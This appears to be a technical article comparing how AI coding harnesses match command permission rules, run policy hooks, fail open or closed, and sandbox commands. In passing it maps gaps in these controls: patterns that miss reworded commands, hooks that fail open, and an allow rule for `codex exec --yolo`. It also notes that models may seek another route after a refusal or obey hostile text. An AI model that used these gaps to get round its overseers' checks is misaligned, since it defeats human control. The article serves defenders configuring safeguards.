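| VS Code | November 2026 | each subcommand, or the full line | a command or a regular expression |
| Cursor's command-line agent | August 2026 | the first word, and optionally the arguments | text with wildcards |

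Claude Code splits a line at `&&`, `||`, `;`, `|`, `|&`, `&` and line breaks. It then removes a fixed set of wrappers, commands that run another command given as their argument. The set includes `timeout`, `time`, `nice`, `nohup` and `stdbuf`, a few words built into shells, and `xargs` when it has no options. A rule for `npm test` therefore covers the first half of the example command. A chain runs without a prompt only if every part is allowed. A deny or ask rule applies if it matches any part, including one nested inside a loop or a substitution.

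Rules also differ in how they treat variable assignments at the start of a command. An allow rule for `npm test` matches `NODE_ENV=test npm test` because Anthropic lists that variable as safe, but it doesn't match if the command sets an unlisted variable. A deny or ask rule matches no matter which variables the command sets.

The wrapper list omits some programs that run other commands, such as `npx`, `docker exec` and `devbox run`. An allow rule for `devbox run *` approves whatever comes after those words, so Anthropic recommends a separate rule for each inner command, such as `devbox run npm test`. A prefix rule can't approve `watch`, or `find` with an action like `-delete`, so the user has to write a rule containing the exact command. An exact rule also fails if the command contains a star, because Claude Code treats a star in a rule as a wildcard.

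Codex compares lists instead of text. It turns `gh pr view 7888` into `["gh", "pr", "view", "7888"]`, and a rule matches if its list is the same as the start of the command's list. A position in the rule's list can hold alternatives, such as `["view", "list"]`, but OpenAI provides no wildcard. OpenAI also doesn't describe removing wrappers like `timeout`, so a Codex rule for `npm test` apparently doesn't cover the tests in the example command.

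When the model passes a script to Bash, Codex splits it into separate commands only if it consists of plain words joined by `&&`, `||`, `;` or `|`. If the script contains a redirection, a variable, a wildcard, a substitution or control flow, Codex keeps it whole and applies the rules to a list of three items: `bash`, `-lc` and the text of the script. OpenAI calls this "conservative behavior", which is accurate for allow rules, because an allow rule for `git` can't match a list that starts with `bash`. But a `forbidden` rule for a program inside the script can't match either, which leaves protection to the sandbox and the approval policy.

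Gemini CLI runs commands through `bash -c`, or through PowerShell on Windows, according to Google's *Shell tool (`run_shell_command`)*. It splits chained commands at `&&`, `||` and `;` and blocks the entire command if it disallows any part. Google doesn't list the pipe, `|`, among these operators. The shell patterns `commandPrefix` and `commandRegex` are shorthand for the same test against JSON that Gemini CLI uses for file paths. Gemini CLI puts `"command":"` in front of a rule's regular expression, so matching begins at the start of the command. Adding `^`, which usually marks the start of a text, would refer to the start of the JSON instead, and Google advises against it.

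OpenCode's scanner may produce several command strings from one call. OpenCode checks each one against the rules and applies the strictest result, as it does for a patch to several files. According to Barbaste and colleagues, the scanner has grammars for Bash and PowerShell, and it also works out the paths in commands that handle files. A path outside the project triggers a separate check.

By default, VS Code matches its rules against each subcommand. According to Microsoft, the `matchCommandLine` setting makes a rule apply to the full line instead. The same pattern can then match more. For example, `/^git show\b.*$/` covers a single `git show` command when VS Code splits the line, but on the full line `.*` also covers any commands joined after it.

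Codex, OpenCode and VS Code all use tree-sitter, a library that turns source code into a syntax tree. Their rules still aren't equivalent, because tree-sitter identifies the parts of a command but each maker decides which parts to compare with its rules and how to handle a script that is too complicated.

In Cursor's command-line agent, the rule `Shell(git)` matches the first word of a command, so it covers every `git` subcommand. Cursor says a longer form can also restrict the arguments. Cursor's editor uses a separate list of command prefixes, such as `git status`. Cursor doesn't explain how either system handles chained commands.

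### A space before the star

In Claude Code, the rule `ls *` requires a space after `ls`, so it doesn't match `lsof`. Without the space, `ls*` matches both `ls`, which lists the files in a directory, and `lsof`, which lists the files that running programs have open. Both are harmless, but someone who writes a rule for `ls` probably isn't thinking about `lsof`.

| Harness and pattern | `ls` | `ls -l` | `lsof` |
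|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, `ls *` | matches | matches | no match |
| Claude Code, `ls*` | matches | matches | matches |
| OpenCode, `ls *` | matches | matches | no match |
| OpenCode, `ls*` | matches | matches | matches |
| Codex, `["ls"]` | matches | matches | no match |
| Cursor's editor, `ls` | matches | matches | no match |
| Gemini CLI, prefix `ls` | matches | matches | unclear |
| Gemini CLI, regular expression `ls *` | matches | matches | matches |

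Codex compares whole words, so a rule for `ls` can't match `lsof`. Cursor gives an equivalent example for its editor, where `git` matches `git status` but not `gitk`. Google says only that a prefix matches if the command starts with the given string. Read literally, that means `ls` matches `lsof`, but Google doesn't say whether the match must end at a word boundary.

The last row is the most likely to mislead a translator. In a regular expression, a star means any number of the preceding character, including none, so `ls *` means `ls` followed by any number of spaces and matches `lsof`. The pattern `ls*` is worse because it means an `l` followed by any number of `s` characters, so in Gemini CLI it matches every command that begins with `l`. In VS Code, `/ls*/` isn't tied to the start of the command, so it matches any command that contains an `l`.

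In both Claude Code and OpenCode, `ls *` also matches plain `ls`. In Claude Code, this works only if the final star is the pattern's only wildcard, so `* --help *` matches `npm --help x` but not `npm --help`. A translator has to reproduce this behavior. If it converts `git push *` into the regular expression `^git push .*$`, the expression requires a space after `push`, so it doesn't match `git push` with no arguments.

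On Windows, a command may have more than one name. Claude Code's rules for PowerShell resolve common aliases and ignore letter case, so a rule for `Get-ChildItem` also matches `ls` and `dir`. Google describes nothing similar for Gemini CLI, where a rule for `ls` presumably covers only that spelling. Two developers with the same policy file can therefore get different prompts for the same directory listing.

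### An option before the subcommand

OpenAI's documentation for Codex includes a rule for `gh pr view`, which displays a pull request (a proposed code change) through GitHub's command-line program. The rule has built-in tests. The author lists commands that should match and commands that shouldn't, and Codex checks them when it loads the file. One test expects `gh pr view --repo openai/codex` to match. Another expects no match for this command:

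`gh pr --repo openai/codex view 7888`

A person would read both commands as requests to view a pull request in the `openai/codex` repository. But the third item in the second command is `--repo`, where the pattern has `view`, so the rule doesn't apply. A rule with the same wording would also fail to match the second command in Claude Code and OpenCode, where everything before the star has to match as written, and in Gemini CLI, whose prefix has the same limit.

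To recognise the second command, a harness would have to treat the word after `--repo` as that option's value. Otherwise `openai/codex` looks like the subcommand. Which options take values differs for every program and changes as programs gain options. Someone writing a rule can use a looser pattern instead, but it will match more commands. In Cursor's command-line agent, `Shell(gh)` matches both word orders and every other `gh` command, including the one that merges the pull request. Claude Code prints a warning at startup about an allow rule with a star before the subcommand, such as `git * main`, because the star also matches any options placed there.

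The missed match matters more for some decisions than others. If the rule allows `gh pr view`, the result is an extra prompt or a command that stays in the sandbox. If the rule requires a prompt, as OpenAI's does, Codex handles the command as it would any command without a rule.

Word order also matters when a user approves a command and asks not to see the prompt again, because the harness has to decide how many of the command's leading words to keep. OpenCode looks up the number in a dictionary of about 130 entries, which a language model generated, according to Barbaste and colleagues. The entry for `git` is 2, so approving `git commit -m "Fix test"` saves `git commit *`. The entry for `npm run` is 3, which keeps the script's name. VS Code offers a suggested prefix or the exact command. Codex may suggest a prefix, which OpenAI tells users to review carefully. Trębacz and colleagues at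 OpenAI report finding a rule in their coworkers' settings that always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which starts another Codex without approvals or a sandbox.

### Two allowed commands joined together

Suppose the team has allowed `git status` and `npm test` in each harness. The model requests `git status && npm test`, and later `git status && npm test > results.txt`, which saves the test output in the project folder.

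| Harness | Joined | Joined, with the redirection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | runs | depends also on the file rules for `results.txt` |
| Codex, recommended setting | runs outside the sandbox | runs inside the sandbox |
| Gemini CLI | runs | asks, unless the `npm test` rule permits redirection |
| OpenCode | runs | unclear |
| VS Code, Manual permissions | runs | probably runs |
| Cursor's command-line agent | unclear | unclear |

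The harnesses that document joined commands agree about the first request but differ on the second, which adds a redirection. Claude Code still applies the two command rules and also checks the output file as if the model had written it with the editing tool. It has checked files used as input since version 2.1.257, and files written by `tee` since version 2.1.269. Codex no longer splits the script, so neither allow rule matches and the tests lose their exemption from the sandbox. Gemini CLI asks the user. In headless mode it turns "ask" into "deny", so the second request would fail on a build server where the first one works.

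VS Code has an experimental setting for file writes that it detects in commands. By default, the setting requires approval only for writes outside the workspace, so writing to `results.txt` shouldn't cause a prompt. OpenCode doesn't document whether the strings from its scanner include redirections, but this may not matter for a pattern like `npm test *`.

A chain of commands can be unsafe even if each command passes a separate check. Claude Code runs `cd` within the project and read-only `git` commands without asking, but in Manual mode it asks about the two together if `cd` changes the directory, because running `git` in a new directory can execute scripts stored there. It also asks about an otherwise read-only line that sets `PATH`, the variable that determines where the shell looks for programs. A translator that copies Claude Code's list of safe commands to another harness doesn't copy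 these checks.

A parser may also fail. Claude Code asks about a command it can't fully parse instead of treating it as read-only, and in Manual mode it always asks about read-only commands longer than 10,000 characters. If a line ends in `&&` with nothing after it, the allow rules for its parts don't apply. If OpenCode's optional experimental scanner can't analyse a command, it produces an error, which OpenCode distinguishes from a refusal. Microsoft warns that VS Code parses zsh and fish commands with a Bash grammar and may miss differences in syntax. This could affect the many Mac developers who use zsh.

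### Lines 3 and 4 of the example policy

Line 3 is "Ask before `git push`" and line 4 is "Refuse `curl`". Their closest forms in each harness are short:

| Harness | Line 3 | Line 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | `Bash(git push *)` in the ask list | `Bash(curl *)` in the deny list |
| Codex | `["git", "push"]` with `prompt` | `["curl"]` with `forbidden` |
| Gemini CLI | prefix `git push` with `ask_user` | prefix `curl` with `deny` |
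| OpenCode | `git push *` with `ask` | `curl *` with `deny` |
| VS Code | `"git push": false` | no equivalent, because `false` only asks |
| Cursor's command-line agent | no ask list | `Shell(curl)` in the deny list |

In Cursor's command-line agent, the team could put `Shell(git:push*)` in the deny list, but the agent would then refuse pushes instead of asking about them. The team could also replace line 2's `Shell(git)` with a list of permitted subcommands and leave pushes to the agent's default.

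Whether a translation is conservative depends on what each pattern matches. Write *M*(*p*) for the set of commands that pattern *p* matches in its own harness, and let *q* be the translated pattern in the new one. If unmatched commands get a prompt in the new harness and the strictest matching rule wins there, then

- for an allow rule, *q* must match nothing extra: *M*(*q*) ⊆ *M*(*p*)
- for an ask or deny rule, *q* must miss nothing: *M*(*q*) ⊇ *M*(*p*)

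When an exact match isn't available, a translator should therefore make allow patterns narrower and deny patterns broader.

Line 3 fails this test when it moves from Claude Code to Codex. Claude Code's ask rule also covers a push behind one of the listed wrappers or inside a more complicated script. Codex's prefix rule covers neither, as far as OpenAI's documentation shows. This probably matters little on Codex's recommended setting, because a push needs the network and the sandbox blocks network access by default. A push that the rule misses should therefore still need approval to leave the sandbox. If the team turns on network access for the sandbox, such a push no longer needs that approval.

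The team can test its Codex rules without running an agent by using `codex execpolicy check`, which takes a rules file and a command and reports the matching rules and the strictest decision. A translator could use it to compare Codex's decisions with a list of expected ones. File locations also need attention, because OpenAI's *Execpolicy quickstart* (2025) records that these files moved in December 2025 from a folder named `policy` to one named `rules`.

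For line 4, someone might prefer to allow `curl` for one trusted site. Anthropic gives a Claude Code rule that limits `curl` to GitHub addresses as an example of why patterns for a command's arguments are "fragile". The same request can be written in many ways, and the pattern covers only one. Anthropic recommends denying `curl` and similar programs, then allowing Claude Code's own web tool for the chosen domains. When the restriction must hold, it advises adding the sandbox's network list.

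### How much protection the vendors claim

Most vendors acknowledge limits to their command rules. Anthropic says that a deny or ask rule "isn't a security boundary around the program", because the rule matches the command's text and a program can start in other ways. Microsoft calls terminal approval in VS Code "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary". Cursor's *Agent Security* describes the editor's run modes, including the command allowlist, in nearly the same words.

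OpenCode's *Security* describes the permission system as a "UX feature" that keeps users aware of what the agent is doing. It says OpenCode has no sandbox, and it recommends a Docker container to anyone who needs isolation.

Google has changed its position, at least in wording. On an older page about Gemini CLI, it warned that command restrictions in the `excludeTools` setting relied on simple string matching and were "not a security mechanism", and it recommended listing permitted commands instead of forbidden ones. On the newer page, Google drops the warning, calls the validation "secure and flexible", and directs users to the policy engine to block commands. The policy engine still compares command text with a prefix or a regular expression, so the reason for the old warning seems to apply to it as well.

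OpenAI's page on Codex rules has no such warning. A warning is less necessary for allow rules in Codex, because a command that fails to match usually stays in the sandbox.

Command rules are still useful for other purposes. OpenAI (2026), describing its own staff's use of Codex, says it writes rules so that Codex doesn't treat every shell command as equally safe. Ordinary commands can run without approval, while specific dangerous ones require review or are blocked. Its published sample allows `gh pr view`, `gh pr list` and three commands that inspect Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. Each pattern names a program and a read-only subcommand.

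Anthropic similarly presents allowlists as a remedy for prompt fatigue. Fewer prompts may improve security as well as convenience, because testers in Anthropic's experiment refused fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts.

Command rules can also stop honest mistakes. Anthropic says that a deny or ask rule covers the form of a command that Claude usually produces. A model that pushes code because it misunderstood the task will most likely write `git push`, and a rule for that command will catch it. The rule is less reliable when the model is looking for another way to finish the task after a refusal, or when it is following instructions in hostile text. Anthropic gives no figure for "usually", so it is hard to estimate how much of the risk the rule removes.

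By this standard, a command rule suits line 3 better than line 4. The team wants a colleague to notice a push before it happens, and the pushes that need noticing will nearly always use the ordinary spelling of the command. Line 4 works as a reminder to use another tool, but if it is meant to keep data on the machine, the operating system can enforce that more firmly than any pattern can.

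## What hooks can decide and what happens when they fail

A permission rule can only match a pattern, but a hook is a program and can check anything its author can code. Before a `git commit`, for example, a hook could search the changes for access keys, which no Claude Code permission rule can do. A team can write one hook script and register it in several harnesses, but harnesses differ in when they run the script, what data they pass to it, how they read its reply, and what they do if no reply comes.

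### The exchange between harness and hook

Suppose the team enforces line 4 of the example policy, the ban on `curl`, with a hook in Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, the exchange has four steps:

1. The model requests a `curl` command. This triggers the event `PreToolUse`, which comes after the model has written a call's inputs and before the call runs.
2. Claude Code compares the tool's name with the hook's matcher, here `Bash`. An optional `if` field can narrow the match further with a permission pattern such as `Bash(curl *)`.
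3. Claude Code starts the script and sends it JSON that includes the working directory, the permission mode, the tool's name and the tool's inputs.
4. The script replies through its exit code (the number a program returns when it ends), its printed output, or both.

If the script exits with code 0 and prints nothing, the hook has made no decision and the usual permission checks continue. Exit code 2 blocks the call even if the script also printed an approval, and the model receives the script's error text as the reason. Any other code normally counts as an error in the hook and doesn't block the call. That includes code 1, the standard failure code for Unix programs, so Anthropic tells people who write policy hooks to use code 2.

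For finer control, a script can exit with 0 and print a JSON object containing `allow`, `deny`, `ask` or `defer`. The `defer` decision works only in headless mode and ends the turn so that someone can resume the call later. The JSON object can also rewrite the call's inputs. Neither deferring nor rewriting fits the order deny < ask < allow. If only one of two harnesses has a hook that turns `npm install` into `npm ci`, both can allow the call and still run different commands.

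If the user's shell profile prints a greeting before a hook's JSON reply, Claude Code treats the whole output as plain text, so a `deny` in it has no effect. Exit code 2 is safer for a ban because it doesn't depend on the output.

A hook also has to run to have any effect. If a user mentions a file with `@` in a prompt, Claude Code by default inserts the file's contents without a tool call. A hook that protects `.env` therefore doesn't run, although a deny rule for reading `.env` still applies. On Windows without Git Bash, Claude Code has a PowerShell tool and no Bash tool, so a hook with the matcher `Bash` never runs there. Anthropic recommends the matcher `Bash|PowerShell`.

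A pattern can also cover less in the `if` field than in a deny rule. For example, `Edit(src/**)` in an `if` field covers only the `src` folder in the working directory. Anthropic describes the `if` filter as best-effort and recommends permission rules for anything that must be enforced.

### One refusal in several formats

To refuse `curl` in Claude Code, the script prints this:

```json
{
  "hookSpecificOutput": {
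    "hookEventName": "PreToolUse",
    "permissionDecision": "deny",
    "permissionDecisionReason": "Use the web tool instead of curl"
  }
}
```

Codex uses the same format. Vaughan (2026), in *PermissionRequest Hooks as a Programmatic Policy Engine*, gives a Codex script that prints an object with exactly these fields. Cursor's *Hooks* describes a flatter reply:

```json
{
  "permission": "deny",
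  "user_message": "This project does not allow curl",
  "agent_message": "Use the web tool instead of curl"
}
```

| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | `PreToolUse` | `PreToolUse` | `preToolUse` |
| Decision field | `permissionDecision` | `permissionDecision` | `permission` |
| Exit code 2 | blocks | blocks | blocks |
| Can the hook rewrite the call? | yes | yes | yes |
| If the hook crashes | continues by default | continues | continues by default |

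Gemini CLI's hooks can also block or rewrite a call, and the call continues if the hook crashes. This description comes from agentseam, an open-source library that connects one hook script to many agents. Its developers based it on Google's source code in August 2026.

### Where hooks stand in the order of checks

Although Claude Code runs `PreToolUse` hooks before it checks the permission rules, a hook can't override a restriction. If a hook returns `allow`, Claude Code skips most prompts that would otherwise appear, but it still evaluates the deny and ask rules. Let *h* be the hook's decision and *r* the strictest decision among the matching deny and ask rules, or allow if none match. Apart from a few actions that always need approval, the result is

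min(*h*, *r*)

For line 3, a hook that allows `git push` therefore still leads to a prompt, and a hook that denies it blocks the push.

If several hooks match, Claude Code runs them in parallel, and the strictest decision wins, according to *mental model*, an undated third-party summary. Cursor also runs every matching hook, but when replies conflict, the higher-ranking source takes precedence, in the order enterprise, team, project, user. Read literally, this rule lets a project hook that allows a call override a user's own hook that denies it. A developer's personal safety hook would therefore protect them in Claude Code but might not in Cursor.

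Claude Code has a second event, `PermissionRequest`, for calls that need a permission decision. A hook can answer these requests on the user's behalf, but only through JSON. Exit code 2 has no effect here, so a script that blocks calls at `PreToolUse` may not block them under `PermissionRequest`.

Docker Agent similarly has some hooks that run before its permission rules and others that run only on calls that would prompt the user. Once the team adds line 2, which allows all `git` commands, `git reset --hard` no longer prompts, so only the hooks that run before the rules still check it.

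### Whether Codex's shared names bring shared behaviour

*Async Hooks and MCP Tool Hooks in Codex CLI v0.148.0* (Vaughan, 2026) lists eleven hook events for Codex as of August. Claude Code uses all eleven names and has 22 other events. Much of the behaviour also matches. *Codex CLI Adapter*, the documentation for a third-party translation tool, describes the reply format and exit codes as shared. OpenAI says Codex launches matching command hooks concurrently, so one hook can't stop another from starting. Claude Code's parallel hooks have the same limit.

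The data passed to the hook differs more. Codex labels file edits `apply_patch`, while Claude Code uses `Edit` or `Write`. A script that checks for the name `Edit` and looks for a file path in Claude Code's format would need changes to protect the same files in Codex. A script that only inspects shell commands should need fewer changes.

Codex doesn't run a command hook until someone has reviewed and trusted it, unless an administrator manages the hook. In headless mode, Claude Code appears to run a project's hooks even in a folder that nobody has trusted. On a fresh build server, the team's `curl` hook might therefore run in Claude Code but not in Codex.

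Even a hook's approval may mean different things in different harnesses. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Hooks Graduate to Stable*, diagrams the order of checks in Codex version 0.124, from April. In the diagram, a request still goes to the reviewing model and the user after a `PermissionRequest` hook returns `allow`. In Claude Code, the hook's `allow` replaces the user's answer. If the diagram is right, a hook written to remove prompts would do so in Claude Code but not in that version of Codex. The diagram is one blogger's sketch, so the difference is worth testing before anyone relies on it.

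Shared names therefore make it easier to port a script that refuses shell commands. They are less reliable for file edits and approvals.

### Claude Code hooks running in Cursor

Cursor goes beyond similar names and runs hooks directly from Claude Code's settings files. According to Cursor's *Third Party Hooks*, this is on by default, so a developer who installs Cursor may already have Claude Code hooks running in it. Cursor translates the event names, tool names and replies:

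| In the Claude Code hook | What happens in Cursor |
|---|---|
| Matcher `Bash` | becomes `Shell` |
| Matchers `Edit` and `Write` | both become `Write` |
| Matcher `Glob` | unsupported |
| Event `PermissionRequest` | unsupported |
| Reply `deny` | blocks the call |
| Reply `ask` | accepted but not enforced before a tool call |
| Reason for a refusal | becomes the message to the user |
| Valid JSON printed with exit code 1 | the hook counts as failed and the call proceeds |

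A hook that refuses `curl` should keep working in Cursor, but one that implements line 3 by returning `ask` for `git push` won't. Claude Code responds to `ask` by prompting the user. Cursor ignores it, so the push runs without a prompt if Cursor's own settings allow `git`. Cursor does support `ask` in `beforeShellExecution`, a separate native event for shell commands, so the team could write a Cursor hook for this line.

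The change to the reason is easier to miss. Claude Code gives the model the reason for a refusal, but Cursor maps the same field to `user_message`, which is shown to the user, and has a separate field for the model. The call is still blocked, but the model may not receive the advice to use the web tool.

A script that prints a JSON `deny` and exits with code 1 also gives different results in Claude Code and Cursor. Claude Code normally ignores the exit code if the JSON is valid, so the call is still denied. Cursor treats exit code 1 as a hook failure and lets the call proceed. Exiting with code 2 instead avoids this problem.

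Cursor doesn't list Claude Code's `if` field among the features it supports. Suppose a script rejects every command it receives and relies on `if` to send it only `curl` commands. If Cursor ignores the field, the script will block every shell command. This would at least err on the side of caution, and the team would notice quickly.

Cursor's sample Claude Code settings file contains a mistake in the other direction. It uses the matcher `Shell`, but Claude Code calls its shell tool `Bash` and matches plain names like `Shell` exactly. A hook copied from the sample into a project would run in Cursor but never in Claude Code.

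Whether a hook runs can also depend on where the agent runs. Cursor's cloud agents sometimes begin in a read-only environment, and hooks don't run during those turns. This matters little for lines 2 and 3, because the agent can't change files yet. But line 1 is about reading, and its hook wouldn't run while the agent first explores the project.

Other harnesses are also moving toward Claude Code's formats. Barbaste and colleagues found that OpenHands reads Claude Code's plugin format. Claude Code plugins can contain hooks, but reading the format doesn't mean that OpenHands runs those hooks with the same effect.

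### Failing open and failing closed

A hook can crash, time out or never start because someone mistyped its path. A harness fails open if it then lets the call continue, and fails closed if it refuses the call. In Claude Code, failing open means the call goes through the remaining permission checks as if the hook had made no decision. If a hook that checks `curl` commands breaks in Manual mode, Claude Code probably prompts the user, but if an allow rule covers `curl`, the command runs.

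Hooks in Claude Code and Cursor fail open by default. Authors can change this with `failClosed: true` in Cursor and, from version 2.1.295, `onFailure: "block"` in Claude Code. The Claude Code setting works for hooks that run a command or contact a web address, but not for hooks that call an MCP tool. Cursor doesn't list `onFailure` among the Claude Code features it supports, so a hook that fails closed in Claude Code may fail open when Cursor loads the same file.

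Whether a failed hook blocks the call can depend on what other software is installed. On Windows without Git Bash, a Claude Code hook written as an ordinary shell command can block the call when it fails, even if `onFailure` isn't set. If the user later installs Git for Windows, the same hook can start to fail open. Anthropic recommends setting `onFailure` explicitly so that the result doesn't change.

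If a hook is set to fail closed with `onFailure: "block"` and its script is missing, Claude Code refuses every shell command that the hook matches, even `ls`. Harness makers may prefer the open default for this reason, since a typo in an optional formatting hook shouldn't stop all work. Failing closed is better for a hook that replaces a deny rule, because otherwise the translation is conservative only while the script works.

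The closed setting, `onFailure: "block"`, still doesn't catch every mistake. If the shell profile adds a greeting to a hook's JSON refusal, Claude Code reads the output as plain text, which it doesn't treat as a failure, so the refusal is lost.

agentseam's developers have graded this behaviour for 27 agents and 13 kinds of event, such as the moment before a tool call or the end of a session. Version 0.5.0 gives these results:

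| Grade | Meaning | Cells out of 351 | Agents, before a tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| enforced | blocks, and fails closed | 0 | 0 |
| enforceable | blocks, and can be set to fail closed | 2 | 1 |
| best-effort | blocks, but fails open | 46 | 16 |
| detect | can only observe afterwards | 74 | 0 |
| none | agentseam has no way to block | 229 | 10 |

Cursor is the only agent graded enforceable before a tool call. Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot are among the 16 graded best-effort. agentseam can turn an error inside a user's check into a refusal, but it can't stop the call once the hook process has died or timed out. Only the harness can do that.

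The large number in the last row may overstate how many agents cannot block a tool call. Of the ten agents graded "none" before a tool call, Aider and Zed have no hooks. The other eight, including OpenCode, have no agentseam adapter, and some of them may be able to block calls by their own means.

Only four of the 27 agents are graded from a live run, which was complete for Claude Code and partial for Codex, Cursor and VS Code Copilot. Of the other 13 agents where agentseam can block a tool call before it runs, Gemini CLI is graded from source code and the other 12 from vendors' documentation or a third-party installation.

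Documentation can be wrong about the data a hook receives. In the forum thread *Inconsistent Hook Payload*, a user of Cursor 3.13.25 posted data that a hook had received, which lacked the `agent_message` field that Cursor documents. A hook that relied on that field would have failed or checked nothing.

agentseam's developers allow for this by capping each grade at what its evidence can support, so documentation alone can't earn the grade "enforced". The cap makes the matrix more trustworthy, but it also means that the zero partly reflects missing tests. Mistral Vibe, for example, has a documented setting for failing closed but is still graded best-effort.

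Claude Code's grade looks out of date. The live run took place on 7 September 2026, and the matrix doesn't reflect `onFailure: "block"`. With that option, Claude Code fits agentseam's own definition of enforceable. It would still not be enforced, because the default is open. (agentseam also converts static permission rules, which is a separate job from connecting hooks.)

### Refusing an action and hiding its result

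Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) describe a similar matrix in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, for a library called AgentAssert. It records whether each host can stop an action before it happens, whereas agentseam grades what happens if a hook fails. A post-action denial only withholds the result, because the action has already run. They argue that a framework offering only post-action denial shouldn't describe itself as enforcing a policy, because users will misunderstand the claim.

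Withholding the result of a `git push` is useless because the colleagues' server has already changed. For line 1 of the example policy, hiding the contents of `.env` after a read may be enough, provided nothing has reached the model or left the machine. Claude Code's `PostToolUse` hook can replace any tool's result. Cursor documents the same ability only for MCP tools, but its `beforeReadFile` hook receives a file's contents before the model does. A hook that inspects contents could also catch a password in an old log file, which a path rule for `.env` would miss.

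Bhardwaj and colleagues identify three places to intercept an action: a hook inside the agent framework, a program between the agent and its tool servers, and a proxy between the agent and the model's provider. They consider the second the only one that is both structured and independent of the framework. It suits agents whose tools all come from servers. But coding harnesses usually have built-in shell and file tools, so a program in front of the MCP servers could enforce line 5 but not the other four.

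Their library evaluates each policy in one place and converts the decision for each host. But in an earlier version, the same condition worked during enforcement and silently came out false during measurement, because one adapter supplied its data as nested objects and another as a flat list of names. A shared script that receives Claude Code's inputs in one harness and Codex's in another could fail in the same way.

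AgentAssert also adds a third outcome, "unevaluated", for calls where a check reached no verdict. If a hook crashes and the call goes ahead, a log that records only refusals looks the same as one from a day with no violations. Counting the call as compliant would overstate the policy's reliability and counting it as a violation would understate it, so AgentAssert leaves such calls out of the calculation. The number of unevaluated calls would be worth reporting separately when comparing two harnesses, because it shows how often each one ran without the check.

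Most of the paper is about a different question, whether agents that use the same model fail on the same tasks. Two agents ran the same small model on 6,000 simulated retail and financial tasks, with one handing its work to the other. Both failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one did. Giving the second agent a different model reduced this overlap to 74% or 79%, depending on the model.

Claude Code and Cursor both support hooks that use a language model to make a decision. If the model reviewing a call is the same one that requested it, it may repeat the misunderstanding that led to the call. The experiment is only indirect evidence of this, since the second agent did further work instead of reviewing the first agent's actions. But it gives a team some reason to use a different model for such a hook, or ordinary code where code can make the decision.

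## Whether a sandbox can stand in for a permission rule

Rules and hooks mostly check a request before anything runs, while a sandbox limits the resulting process, whatever the request was. Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* distinguishes between whether an action can run without confirmation and which resources the process can access when it runs.

The operating system enforces a sandbox without matching command text against patterns, so differences in how harnesses split and match commands don't affect what a sandboxed process can reach. This makes a sandbox an attractive common layer for someone who uses several harnesses.

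### How operating systems enforce a sandbox

On macOS, Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Zed all use Seatbelt, a built-in sandboxing framework. The harness starts a command with a profile that defines what the command may access, and macOS applies that profile to the command and every process it starts.

On Linux, Claude Code, Codex and Zed use Bubblewrap, a program that gives a process its own view of the file system and network. Codex adds seccomp, which filters the requests a process can make to the kernel. Cursor uses Landlock, a kernel feature that restricts file access, and falls back to Bubblewrap.

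Sandbox support varies most on Windows. Claude Code has no sandbox on native Windows, and Zed's *Sandboxing* says the editor's sandbox works only inside WSL, the Linux environment that Windows can run. Codex has a native Windows sandbox, whose stronger version uses separate low-privilege accounts and firewall rules. VS Code's Windows sandbox is still experimental.

Because the mechanisms differ, one setting can have different effects. GitHub (2026) announced a local sandbox for Copilot with "a consistent isolation experience across macOS, Linux, and Windows". But GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings* lists three different effects for the setting "Allow local network":

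- On macOS, it can let a command connect to a development server on the same machine.
- On Linux, a command has its own private network space and can't connect directly to that server, whatever the setting.
- On Windows, it also opens private networks, and rules about individual hosts don't work unless it is on.

The default differs even between GitHub's own products. The setting is on in the Copilot app and off in Copilot CLI, the command-line version.

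Claude Code has similar differences between operating systems. When its sandbox is on and the user has allowed the host, `git push` over SSH, an encrypted connection that Git often uses, works on Linux but fails on a Mac.

Harnesses also differ in what they do if the sandbox can't start. By default, Claude Code runs the commands without it, and Zed may do so on Linux with a warning. Codex and Copilot won't run a command if the system can't enforce the chosen limits. The command-line version of Devin, a coding agent, won't start at all, according to its documentation. Administrators can make Claude Code equally strict with the setting `failIfUnavailable`.

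### Defaults and coverage

The table lists each sandbox's default settings when the sandbox is turned on. The Claude Code entries are from October 2026, the Codex entries from June, and the Cursor and VS Code entries from November. GitHub's and Zed's pages are undated.

| Sandbox | Reading | Writing | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | nearly the whole computer | working directory, added directories, a temporary folder | no hosts at first, and each new one needs approval |
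| Codex, `workspace-write` mode | apparently most of the disk | workspace and temporary folders, except `.git` and Codex's settings | off |
| Cursor | files outside the workspace too | workspace and temporary folders, except some settings | a built-in list of hosts, plus the user's own |
| VS Code with Copilot | configured paths | configured paths | open |
| Copilot CLI | the repository and selected system and tool folders | working directory, `.git`, temporary folders, some caches | open, except the local network |
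| Zed | most of the disk | project folders except `.git`, a temporary folder | blocked until the user approves |

A sandbox for shell commands doesn't necessarily cover the harness's other tools. In Claude Code, file tools, local MCP servers and hooks all run outside the sandbox. VS Code's file tools also run outside it, but users can include MCP servers. Copilot CLI includes MCP servers by default. According to *GitHub Copilot Sandboxing*, a summary on a personal website, Copilot CLI's file tools follow the same limits only through best-effort checks in Copilot's own code.

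OpenAI's *Sandbox* says that Codex's limits apply to its built-in file operations as well as to the commands it starts. Zed's sandbox covers its tool for fetching web pages. In Cursor, the Read Access setting governs file reads by both the agent itself and sandboxed commands. By default it allows reads outside the workspace, but since version 3.23 users can choose a stricter option that makes the agent ask first.

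These differences affect even an ordinary `git commit`. Claude Code and Copilot CLI let a sandboxed command write most of what a commit needs. Zed and Codex make `.git` read-only. In Zed, no approval can change that while the command is sandboxed, so the commit has to run outside the sandbox.

The harnesses also combine allowed and denied paths differently. When Claude Code's sandbox settings for reading overlap, the setting for the narrower path applies. An older edition of Anthropic's *Sandboxing* page said that an allowed path took precedence over a denied one. If a user allows reads in a project but denies them in its `secrets` folder, a sandboxed command could read that folder according to the older description but not the newer one.

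Copilot blocks access to a denied folder even when it is inside an allowed one. Cursor's *sandbox.json reference* lists no field for denying reads of a particular file, so users list such files in `.cursorignore`. Cursor combines the extra paths from every source and always blocks a host that is both allowed and denied.

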